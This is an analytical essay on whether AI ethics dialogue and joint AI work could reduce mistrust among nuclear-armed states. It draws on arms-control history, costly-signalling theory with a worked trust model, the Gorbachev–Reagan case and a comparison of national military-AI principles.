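# AI ethics dialogue and joint AI development among nuclear-armed states

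## Nuclear-armed states, military AI and the case for working together

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer wrote in 2025 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that all nine are modernising their nuclear forces. All nine are also investing in artificial intelligence (AI) for their armed forces. Some researchers have suggested that these states would distrust each other less if they discussed the ethics of AI and worked together on civilian, and perhaps even military, AI systems. Whether this would work depends partly on AI itself and partly on how rivals come to trust each other, which is a much older question.

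Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack and to order, or withhold, a response. During the cold war, the Soviet Union and the United States both built rule-based AI into NC3, meaning software that follows rules its developers wrote. Early-warning software of this kind uses sensor data to detect a missile launch and work out where the missile is heading, then passes the result to human operators to check. Chernavskikh, in a background paper for SIPRI (2024), contrasts such programs, which are narrow but predictable, with machine learning, in which software learns statistical patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by developers. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far states have introduced machine learning into NC3, because states keep such information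 secret.

Much military AI is used outside NC3. One important type is the decision-support system, software that sorts information or recommends actions to a human who formally decides. Some only arrange data so that a unit can see its situation, while others predict what will happen next or propose what to do. Even when an officer uses one to plan a conventional air campaign, the software may affect whether someone else has to make a nuclear decision.

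### How AI outside nuclear command can raise nuclear risk

The simplest effect of military AI is on the time available for decisions. If software finds targets and proposes responses faster than staff officers can, each side has reason to fear being slower, and leaders have less time to ask whether an alarm is real. How much this matters depends on how a state keeps its weapons. Russia and the United States hold some of theirs ready to launch within minutes, on warning of an attack. China and India, according to SIPRI, typically store warheads apart from launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to reconsider. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov once had enough time to doubt a warning of incoming missiles, which proved false, and chose not to report it.

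Recommendations can also mislead the person who receives them. Users often cannot tell how a machine-learning system reached its result, and people under pressure tend to accept a machine's output, which researchers call automation bias. Predicting an adversary's intentions is especially difficult because they must be inferred from actions, whereas a missile's landing point can be calculated from physics. A confident but wrong prediction of intent could start a war. Keeping a human in charge does not remove the problem. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) note in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* that the American Patriot air-defence system hit friendly forces during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although human operators had the final say over launches.

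Nuclear-armed states also fear that AI could help an enemy find their hidden weapons. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after absorbing an attack, and missiles on trucks or in submarines survive mainly because the enemy cannot find them. Better sensors, combined with AI to analyze the data, might locate them. A state that expected this would have a reason to use its weapons early in a crisis, before it lost them. Conventional weapons can also threaten nuclear forces. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that its threshold for using them is higher than the doctrine suggests, but repeating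 such strikes would still be risky.

Using the same equipment for nuclear and conventional missions makes all of this worse. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. During a conventional war, a cyberattack on one of them could look to US officials like an attempt to blind the country's nuclear forces.

### Arms control after New START

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with some means of checking compliance. It has largely lapsed between the United States and Russia, which have the two largest arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) notes that the two arsenals are now uncapped for the first time in more than half a century. New START never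 covered China, whose arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads.

Some informal restraint may survive, but little about it is certain. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for a year if the United States did the same. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that Donald Trump turned the offer down. Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If the deal existed, it would have run out in August. According to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a Russian state media report, by July Russia's representative to the United Nations in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, was accusing Washington of being ready to put warheads back on its delivery systems and to refit some aircraft for nuclear use. This is Moscow's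 account, and Gatilov conceded that the Americans were not yet talking of a direct increase in warheads.

Some diplomacy continues. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that the US government says it sent Russia, China and others detailed proposals on possible first steps. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Croucher notes that they set no date, venue or agenda for it. Their three countries have already held such a dialogue with France and the United Kingdom since 2010, but the Arms Control Association judges that it has produced nothing tangible on arms control.

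When states cannot agree on limits, they can try confidence-building measures. These are usually voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that reduce uncertainty between rivals without limiting their weapons. AI ethics dialogue and joint AI development would be measures of this kind.

### The proposal and its origins

Boulanin and colleagues, who may not have been the first to have the idea, made the proposal in June 2020 at the end of a two-year SIPRI project whose participants came from every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. They recommend getting a realistic picture of the risks, being more open about AI, cooperating on shared problems, and agreeing on limits to AI in nuclear forces. On cooperation, they write that it would be "highly valuable for states to discuss the ethics of AI" and to develop civilian and military applications together where all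 could benefit. They give this recommendation one sentence and don't specify which ethical questions the states should discuss or how an answer would change anyone's conduct.

They make more specific proposals for joint work. They see joint research on testing methods as a common interest, because AI systems built on machine learning are hard to test and every state would like to know that its own are safe. They also suggest working together to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists, and they think AI could help check compliance with arms control treaties. Their military example is a friend-or-foe identification system for underwater vehicles, which could prevent a dangerous mistake at sea, but they think states are less likely to agree to that. They consider direct contact between armed forces more politically fragile than either expert dialogue or scientific cooperation.

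They propose holding the dialogue in three stages. Private experts would meet first, in what diplomats call Track 2 talks, because they can discuss general questions without touching on national secrets. Officials and private experts would then meet together (Track 1.5) to turn the results into policy ideas. Finally, governments would negotiate with each other (Track 1). The United States and China opened their own AI dialogue at this level in 2024.

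States can work together by coordinating or by collaborating. They coordinate when they agree on goals and pursue them separately, for instance by each promising not to interfere with the other's warning satellites. They collaborate when they do the work together, with shared staff, code or data. Coordination requires much less trust and exposes much less information.

The distinction helps in reading Avin and Amadae (2019), a chapter in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, an earlier volume from the same SIPRI project. They worry about cyberattacks on the systems around nuclear weapons. An attacker may not know that a satellite or network serves nuclear forces, and its owner may mistake the cyberattack for the start of a nuclear attack. They call for norms against cyber operations on nuclear systems and personnel, and against using machine learning for cyberattacks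 and influence campaigns. They also want nuclear-armed states to share security practices and defensive technology. They reason that the United States could lose more than anyone if a Russian command system malfunctioned.

Most of that is coordination. Sharing defensive technology comes closer to collaboration, but Avin and Amadae propose neither an ethics dialogue nor joint AI development. They advise keeping machine learning out of nuclear command, which fits poorly with any plan to build military AI together. The chapter supports the general idea that nuclear rivals have common interests, but it doesn't directly support the specific proposal.

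More recent appeals also stop short of joint development. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls on the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally to human control over nuclear use, hold technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation, and report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations. States could adopt all of these rules and disclosures without developing AI together.

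Since Boulanin and colleagues give the proposal so little argument, a reader has to reconstruct the reasoning. It seems to need five premises.

1. Mistrust between nuclear-armed states over AI makes nuclear war likelier.
2. Discussing the ethics of AI can reveal limits that these states already share, or create new ones.
3. Joint work on AI gives each side evidence of the other's intentions and leaves behind lasting contacts.
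4. The trust gained in this way carries over to restraint in military matters.
5. The gain exceeds what the states leak or lose by working together.

The ethics talks and the joint projects might each do some good even if the other failed. But the proposal would fail if trust between the researchers never reached the people who plan for war. It would also not be worth pursuing, however well the rest worked, if the joint work gave one side a better way to find the other's submarines.

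### Does mistrust over AI make nuclear war likelier?

The first premise concerns what states believe about each other's AI, so evidence that military AI is dangerous does not by itself support it. A faulty system can raise a false alarm whatever its owner thinks of other states, and talking to those states about ethics will not repair it.

Boulanin and colleagues have a plausible argument on that point. A state can photograph an opponent's missile silos from orbit, but it cannot see whether the opponent's air defences run on conventional code or a trained model unless the opponent discloses it. It has to guess, and a cautious planner will overestimate the opponent's use of AI. If the state believes that the opponent's investment in AI will one day expose its own second-strike forces, it may build more weapons or keep them on higher alert long before the feared system exists, even if the investment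 had no nuclear purpose. Because the damage here comes from the state's belief, better information could reduce it.

China may be a real example. Chernavskikh and Palayer, in their SIPRI paper, think China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become increasingly autonomous. But they are inferring China's motives, and AI is only part of the worry.

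Most of the reasons for doubt come from Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI. They find it hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use. Several other things would have to go wrong at the same time, and they consider political tension, lack of communication and poor signalling at least as important as AI. If they are right, mistrust over AI may largely be a symptom of broader mistrust, in which case addressing it alone would achieve little. They add that AI could steady relations between roughly equal rivals, because better warning and analysis might make both more confident that they could handle a crisis.

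The fear about hidden weapons may also be exaggerated. To disarm a large nuclear power, an attacker would have to not only find its submarines, silo fields and many airbases but also destroy them at nearly the same time. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the main second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term. They are less confident about India, Pakistan and North Korea, whose forces are smaller and less varied. A mistaken fear can still cause a war, but good information has some chance of dispelling it.

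In 2024 SIPRI listed obstacles that might slow AI's entry into the nuclear domain, including unreliable output, exposure to cyberattack and a shortage of good data. AI has improved greatly since then, and Kimball now describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI tools into both conventional forces and nuclear command. Kimball also writes that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure with AI-enabled autonomous weapons in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but gives none of the details that such a serious claim needs. The technical reasons for calm have probably weakened more than the political ones, which never depended on the quality of the software.

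Mistrust over AI probably adds to the nuclear danger, though it isn't the main cause. Nobody has shown how much it adds, and Chernavskikh and Palayer themselves call the subject relatively underexplored. The effect is likely to be largest where arsenals are small and flight times short, as between India and Pakistan. Yet Kimball, like many people who write about AI and nuclear weapons, focuses first on the United States and China.

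## What trust between nuclear rivals means, and what can change it

Whether joint work on AI could reduce suspicion between nuclear-armed states depends on what trust is and what has changed it in the past. Most research treats trust as a belief about motives. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines it as one state's estimate of how likely another is to prefer returning cooperation to exploiting it. Because it is an estimate, trust in this sense comes in degrees and can be mistaken.

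A state can be predictable without being trustworthy. If it answers every new missile with one of its own, its rivals know what to expect but may still believe it would attack if it saw an opening. Transparency isn't trust either, since governments sometimes show off their weapons to frighten people. Verified compliance means only that someone has checked that a state is keeping a promise. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), it was the first US treaty to let American and Soviet inspectors onto each other's soil. The inspectors could confirm that missiles were gone, regardless of what the other side's leaders intended.

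People who write about military AI often use "trust" more loosely. *Trust by Design?* (Marijan 2025) describes trust between states as the expectation that others will use AI responsibly and predictably and keep their commitments. That broader meaning may be enough for diplomats, because a predictable rival is easier to live with even if its motives are bad. But joint AI development is supposed to provide evidence of intentions, so the narrower meaning is the one that matters here. Marijan also separates trust between states from trust in a system, which is confidence that an AI tool is reliable. For example, a general could trust a targeting program without trusting the country that wrote it.

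### How much trust cooperation requires

Two states that want only safety can still arm against each other, because each sees the other's defensive weapons as a possible preparation for attack and builds more of its own. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In Kydd's model, a state does not know whether its rival is trustworthy, meaning it prefers mutual cooperation, or untrustworthy, meaning it would take advantage whenever it could. The state must decide whether to cooperate anyway, for instance by cutting its forces or opening a laboratory to visitors.

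Let p be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival is trustworthy. For simplicity, suppose that a trustworthy rival will cooperate and an untrustworthy one will not. The table gives illustrative payoffs for the state, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **State cooperates** | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| **State does not cooperate** | T = 3 | P = 2 |

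A state that cooperates can expect pR + (1 − p)S, and a state that doesn't can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is at least as good when

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

P − S is what the state loses by cooperating with a rival that exploits it. R − T is what it gains by cooperating with an honest partner instead of exploiting that partner. With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 2/3, so a state that sees a 50% chance that its rival is trustworthy will refuse to cooperate, even if the rival is in fact trustworthy and both would have been better off cooperating.

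Suppose the rival's leader gives a speech about peace. If trustworthy and untrustworthy states make such speeches equally often, p stays at 0.5. An act raises p only if trustworthy states are more likely than untrustworthy ones to perform it. If 90% of trustworthy states and 30% of untrustworthy ones would perform the act, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75, which is enough for cooperation. Such an act is called a costly signal, and it is evidence of the sender's aims because a hostile state would be less willing to perform it. Giving up tanks, for example, is a greater sacrifice for a country that was planning an invasion than for one that wasn't. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000), an earlier version of the theory, found that reassurance works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the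 sake of cooperation.

The more obviously a joint project serves everyone's interest, the less it reveals about a state's motives, which is a problem for many proposed joint projects on AI. Even a hostile state would prefer that its rival's weapons not go off by accident, so it might well share a permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. It might share methods for testing AI for the same reason. Sharing safety technology may prevent accidents, but it reveals little about motives if hostile and friendly states would both do it.

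With the same numbers, p falls from 0.5 to 0.125 if the rival declines to perform the act. A trustworthy state that declined a joint project only to protect its secrets would therefore look far more dangerous than it is.

Joint work can change the payoffs as well as the beliefs. If it exposes secrets that an untrustworthy partner could use, being exploited becomes worse. If S falls from 0 to −2, the threshold rises to 0.8, and the state whose trust had reached 0.75 would again refuse. Another act, equally informative and independent of the previous one, would raise that state's trust to 0.9, but two projects that the same leader approves for the same reason are hardly independent evidence.

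The formula also omits the rival's trust in the state. Even a trustworthy rival will cooperate only if it trusts the state, so each side must rate the other's trustworthiness highly enough and believe that the other rates it highly enough too.

### Starting small

Rivals that begin with a very low p may never dare to send a signal. Kydd proposes that they start with something less important. The stakes must be high enough that a hostile state won't cooperate just to win a bigger prize later, but low enough that a trustworthy state will take the risk. Kydd proved that, within the model, such a range always exists, however suspicious the two sides are at the start.

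Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. They paired the players at random for a two-round game and paid some, the benign players, most for mutual cooperation and others most for exploiting a partner. Each player knew only the chance, between one third and two thirds, that the partner was benign. First-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much. As Kydd predicted, benign pairs did best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Benign players made fewer than 60% of cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and almost 85% at the highest.

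But the players cooperated much less than the theory implied. When initial trust was low, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80% of the time, even after intermediate stakes. Governments might do better than students playing for a dollar or two, since they have staff to help them think. But "low trust" in this experiment meant a one-in-three chance that the partner was benign, which is probably higher than many officials in Washington or Beijing would estimate for the other side.

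The American psychologist Charles Osgood had worked on the same difficulty in the early 1960s. In his strategy, graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction (GRIT), a state takes small steps on its own. *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) gives ten rules for it. The state keeps its ability to retaliate throughout. It announces each step in advance as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites a response without specifying one, since a specific request sounds like a demand. It then carries out the step on schedule whatever the rival has done, and makes later steps larger only if the rival reciprocates. If the rival doesn't respond, the state keeps taking steps of about the same size for a considerable time.

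In the model, small steps keep the possible loss low, but a hostile state can easily imitate them. This is presumably why the strategy depends so heavily on persistence, since a long public series of gestures is harder to fake than a single one. Few governments have had the discipline to sustain such a series without also making threats. Osgood warned against mixing the two because each destroys the credibility of the other.

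Osgood's main example is the exchange that John F. Kennedy began on 10 June 1963. Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013). He announced that day that the United States would not resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere unless another country did. Five days later Nikita Khrushchev said that he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. According to Bunn's *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023), the two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days and completed a treaty banning most nuclear tests within about six weeks. Bunn adds that in the following months each announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons. They consulted informally about these cuts but did not verify them.

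Osgood considered this a success, though he was judging his own idea. The circumstances were unusually favorable. The Cuban missile crisis had just frightened both governments, and Bunn points out that the Soviet Union had already withdrawn its missiles from Cuba, whereas Russia's war in Ukraine was continuing when he recommended similar steps to Joe Biden. The warmer mood also did not stop the arms race. Twenty years later, Osgood complained that the arms control agreements of the 1970s had let both sides enlarge their nuclear forces.

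Signals can also fail because the recipient explains them away. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, defines a missed opportunity as a case where both sides would have preferred some available agreement to none, and attributes many of them to mistaken inferences about motives. In *Anatomy of Mistrust*, Larson examines five periods between Stalin's death and Gorbachev's rule and concludes that American leaders often refused Soviet offers to negotiate because they feared a trap. Wheeler, Baker and Considine recount in *Trust or verification?* (2016) that officials in the first Reagan administration took even Soviet compliance with treaties as a disguise for cheating. No signal can raise p if the recipient treats both good and bad behaviour as evidence of hostility.

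Missed opportunities are hard to prove, however, because historians have to know what the other side would have accepted. *The Cold War after Stalin's Death*, edited by the historians Klaus Larres and Kenneth Osgood, collects essays on whether an East-West settlement was possible in 1953. Soviet foreign policy changed quickly and dramatically that spring, but the change doesn't show how much Moscow would have given up.

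### Gorbachev's concessions

The end of the cold war is the best test of these theories, because two heavily armed rivals came to trust each other more. In 1981, Ronald Reagan said that Soviet leaders reserved the right to lie and cheat. In Red Square in May 1988, he said that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era.

Mikhail Gorbachev's first large gesture had little effect. In January 1986 he proposed that all states give up nuclear weapons by 2000, and the United States turned him down. Any Soviet leader could have made such a proposal without meaning it. He gave up more that spring, when he told his negotiator at a Stockholm conference on military activities in Europe to accept on-site inspections, against the wishes of the general staff, the defence ministry and the KGB. In February 1987 he stopped making an agreement on intermediate-range missiles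 conditional on limits to Reagan's planned missile defence. In June he accepted inspections at missile factories and storage sites, and in July he offered to give up shorter-range missiles too, in Asia as well as Europe.

The INF Treaty followed in December. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. In 1988 Gorbachev began to withdraw Soviet troops from Afghanistan, let American scientists measure a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil in the Joint Verification Experiment, and announced a unilateral cut of half a million troops.

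Much of this fits Kydd's account. Kydd regards the INF Treaty as the first important costly signal, and a Soviet government that still hoped to dominate Europe would have been much less willing to admit inspectors or accept such unequal cuts. But Reagan made his remark in Red Square about six months before Gorbachev announced the troop cuts, so those cuts can't explain the remark.

Soviet domestic reform probably helped build American trust. Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, let more Soviet Jews emigrate and relaxed censorship. American officials who doubted his arms proposals noticed. Freeing a dissident did not make the Soviet Union easier to attack, so Gorbachev could send such signals before he trusted anybody, with almost no risk of exploitation. An AI project with the same property would have to reveal something about a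 state's aims without giving a hostile partner anything to use, and such a project is hard to find.

A more damaging objection is that the Soviet economy was failing and Gorbachev had no choice. If a hostile but impoverished state would have made the same concessions, they revealed little about his motives. If 60% of untrustworthy states in the worked example would perform the act, rather than 30%, the act raises p from 0.5 to only 0.6, which is below the threshold. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic weakness helped Gorbachev win support at home. But they argue, plausibly, that his main competitors for the leadership in 1985, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, would most likely have continued the confrontation under the same pressure.

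Political risk may have mattered too. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on reassurance, argues that policymakers believe a foreign leader who puts his own position at risk, and that cost alone does not explain which signals they accept. Gorbachev's concessions carried this risk. During Politburo meetings about the Stockholm inspections, the chief of the general staff repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of treason. This quarrel could have influenced the Americans only if they heard about it.

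### Trust between leaders

Kydd explains how Americans came to trust the Soviet Union, while Nicholas Wheeler is more interested in how Gorbachev came to trust Reagan. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), Wheeler argues that leaders who meet face to face can come to care about each other's security, and that in the fullest form of this "bonding trust" they stop calculating the risk of betrayal. Kydd takes the usual view that signals lead leaders to trust each other, but Wheeler thinks leaders can read signals correctly because they already trust each other.

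Wheeler, Baker and Considine find evidence for this in the meetings at Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev said that after Reykjavik he never again spoke of Reagan in private as he had before. But some of their evidence counts against it. In April 1987 Gorbachev complained to George Shultz, the US secretary of state, that the administration was practising extortion, and told the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new. In his memoirs, published in 1996, Gorbachev called the same meeting a milestone. The larger concessions came after this disappointment, which looks more like the persistence Osgood described than like confidence in a friend.

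Gorbachev did get restraint. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, later recalled that the administration did not try to undermine the Soviet government, kept arms talks going despite other disputes, and avoided gloating over concessions. It rarely matched Gorbachev's concessions, but it did not use them against him, and this seems to have been enough for him to continue.

Personal trust is also hard to pass on. Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019) note in *Roundtable XI-4*, a published debate about Wheeler's book, that only one of the book's three cases ended in both bonding and agreement. In another, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, came to trust each other's intentions when they met in Lahore in 1999, but Pakistan's military leaders then sabotaged the rapprochement. Keren Yarhi-Milo, one of the reviewers, objects that Wheeler cannot explain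 how trust spreads from leaders to the rest of a government. Advocates of joint AI work face a harder version of this problem, because computer scientists are further removed from military decisions than prime ministers are.

Leaders also don't need to like each other to make peace. Janice Stein, the other reviewer, points out that Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel disliked each other intensely, yet the peace they made with American help has lasted for decades. Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un each said in 2018 that he trusted the other, but North Korea still has its nuclear weapons. Wheeler replied that the Americans had to mediate because Begin had not seen Sadat's visit to Jerusalem as proof of peaceful intent. He said it was too early to judge Trump and Kim, and acknowledged that one or both of them might be faking the friendship.

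### Can anyone know a rival's intentions?

Some realists, who think that the lack of any authority above states forces them to compete, reject the whole approach. Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to what it wants. In a later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato says that even between 1985 and 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union were acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security as a result. The Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* applies the same reasoning to the two countries that now lead in AI.

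Intentions can also change after a state has read them correctly. However well Reagan understood Gorbachev, he could not have known what Vladimir Putin would want thirty years later. Russia later violated the INF Treaty, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019. *The INF Treaty*, a journal article on the treaty's decline, says that the growth of other countries' missile arsenals was among the changes that led first Moscow and then Washington to reconsider it.

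In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) disagreed with Rosato. The best reply to him is that cooperation doesn't require certainty. A state in the worked example needs p to reach 0.67, and Rosato's evidence that leaders remained uncertain in the late 1980s is compatible with a p of 0.7 or 0.8. Yoder and Haynes add that a rational state can't always assume the worst, because that would mean ignoring information it has. They concede that realism may still describe how people behave, and the behavior of their own players gave them some reason to think so.

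This reply is weaker against changes of intention. A state can protect itself against those only by choosing forms of cooperation that it would not regret if the rival turned hostile. Arms reductions meet this standard fairly well, since a new government in Moscow would have had to build new missiles to replace the ones Gorbachev had destroyed. Sharing knowledge meets it poorly, because an engineer who has learned how another country's AI system works still knows it after the friendship ends.

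### Verification in place of trust

American officials have often claimed that good inspections make trust unnecessary. John Kerry, then US secretary of state, said in 2015 that nothing in the nuclear agreement with Iran depended on promises or trust. This is partly right, because a state loses less from its rival's cheating if inspectors give early warning of it. In the worked example, raising S from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.5, so a state that thinks its rival is as likely to cooperate as to cheat can cooperate without changing its mind about the rival.

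Wheeler, Baker and Considine disagree. They argue that a state must already have some trust before it lets foreign inspectors into its missile factories, and that Gorbachev accepted inspections because he had come to believe Reagan would not abuse them. They also admit that without inspections neither leader could have persuaded the sceptics in his own government. Marijan similarly argues that successful governance of military AI both depends on trust and builds it.

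The Iran agreement shows the limits of relying on verification. The United States withdrew in 2018 even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. The inspectors had established what Iran was doing, but the American objections went beyond that. In 1963, by contrast, Kennedy and Khrushchev made modest cuts without inspections because neither stood to lose much if the other cheated.

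Verification will probably be less useful for AI than it was for missiles. Inspectors could count launchers and watch workers cut them up, but a state can copy or retrain an AI model without leaving anything for inspectors to count. An inspector who examined the model closely enough to learn what it does would also learn much of what its owner wants to hide.

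## What it would mean for nuclear-armed states to share an AI ethics

The proposal's second premise is that nuclear-armed states can discover or create shared limits by discussing the ethics of AI. In the weakest sense, states share an ethics when they use the same words, such as "responsible" or "controllable". They share more if they mean the same things by those words, and still more if their armed forces act on them. Only what armed forces do can make a war less likely, but nearly all the agreement so far is about words.

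### What each state has published

The main international initiatives on military AI already have much ethical vocabulary in common. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) compares them and finds recurring themes, including accountability, fairness, human control, reliability and transparency. National texts differ more, partly because governments write them for different readers. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and India have published principles or ethical advice for their own forces. China, Russia, Pakistan and Israel have mainly explained their positions to foreign diplomats at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, in papers that do not tell officers what to do.

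| State | Main public texts | What they ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Five principles for defence AI (2020); military AI strategy and presidential memorandum (2026) | AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable | How far the 2020 principles still constrain anyone |
| **United Kingdom** | Policy on AI in defence (2022) | Human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, less bias and harm, reliability | How much human involvement a given weapon needs |
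| **France** | Opinion of the defence ethics committee (2021) | No fully autonomous lethal weapons; partly autonomous ones stay under command | Where partial autonomy ends |
| **China** | Position paper on military AI (2021); paper on autonomous weapons (2022) | No use of AI to start wars or seek hegemony; human responsibility; a ban on weapons with five extreme features | Most weapons that anyone is likely to build |
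| **Russia** | Papers for the UN talks | Human responsibility and respect for existing law | The form of human control, which each state would choose |
| **India** | Framework for trustworthy AI in the armed forces (2024) | Reliability, safety and security, transparency, fairness, privacy | How the principles apply to a decision to attack |
| **Pakistan** | Proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons | A ban on weapons without human control | Rules for its own forces |
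| **Israel** | Statements at the UN talks and about its targeting software | Human judgment and respect for existing law | How closely a person must check a proposed target |
| **North Korea** | None known | Nothing | Everything |

The American principles show that policy can change while the text stays in force. In 2020 "responsible" meant that personnel would exercise judgment and care and would answer for what their AI systems did. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit for Congress, describes "Responsible AI" as the Pentagon's approach to putting the principles into practice. But the strategy issued in January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, does not mention them. In its section on responsible AI, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, rejects "utopian idealism" and tells officials to use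 models whose makers do not restrict lawful military uses. He also orders them to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, and writes that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy is meant to remove. This goes a little beyond the strategy itself, where Hegseth lists testing and certification as possible blockers but not ethics. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that the office that is supposed to apply the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. According to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials admit that some AI projects do not closely follow the department's own guidelines.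 A Chinese negotiator who asked what the United States means by "responsible AI" could get different answers from different Pentagon officials.

The British policy is more stable but open to interpretation. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which the Ministry of Defence says could mean live supervision or merely limits set in advance. In France, a standing committee of officers and civilian experts advises the defence minister. In 2021 the committee rejected weapons that could change their own rules of engagement and escape the chain of command, but accepted partly autonomous weapons that a commander still directs.

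China's 2021 position paper condemns using military AI to start wars, pursue hegemony or undermine other countries' sovereignty, but its diplomats have taken a much narrower position on the weapons themselves. In 2022 they described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, operates without any human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns to exceed what humans expected of it. This is usually read as requiring all five features, which would allow a state to build a machine that hunts and kills people unsupervised as long as someone could switch it off.

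Each country's position tends to suit its military situation. The United States, Russia, India and Israel, which have or want advanced programmes, have preferred existing law to a new treaty. Pakistan, which has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, would struggle to match India's spending on them. North Korea has published no principles, and it joined Russia in voting against a 2024 UN resolution on military AI that nearly every other country supported. A government that adopts a principle because it is convenient may drop it when its situation changes, though none of this proves that the moral language is insincere.

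### What "controllable" means

Nearly all of these governments want military AI to stay under control. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defined a system as controllable if someone can monitor its actions and their results, and can take corrective action when needed. The definition doesn't require anyone to approve an action beforehand.

Suppose a state sends a drone to search a stretch of forest for two hours and destroy any mobile missile launchers it finds. Nobody approves the individual strikes, but an operator watches over a radio link and can call the drone back. The drone is controllable under the American definition. It falls outside China's description of an unacceptable weapon because the operator can stop it. Russian diplomats have argued that limits on a weapon's targets, area and time of operation are a form of human control,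 so Russia could accept it too. British policy could probably allow it. Pakistan would probably object, because it wants a person to control the selection and attack of targets.

Suppose the enemy jams the radio link. Under the American definition, the drone is no longer controllable unless its designers made it turn back when it lost contact. Under the Russian approach, it is still controllable because the limits on area and time remain. It now has one more of China's five features, but it still lacks the last two if it attacks only launchers and does not keep learning. If the launchers carry nuclear missiles, their owner will care a great deal about this case, and a joint promise to keep AI "controllable" would not settle whether the drone complies.

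"Controllable" can also mean protected from outside interference. In Chinese technology policy, "secure and controllable" products are often those that a foreign supplier cannot disable or use for spying. The White House uses the word "assurance" for a similar goal, that no company or adversary should be able to switch off or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. The two governments could therefore sign a statement on controllable AI while one meant preventing accidents and the other meant reducing the risks of imported chips.

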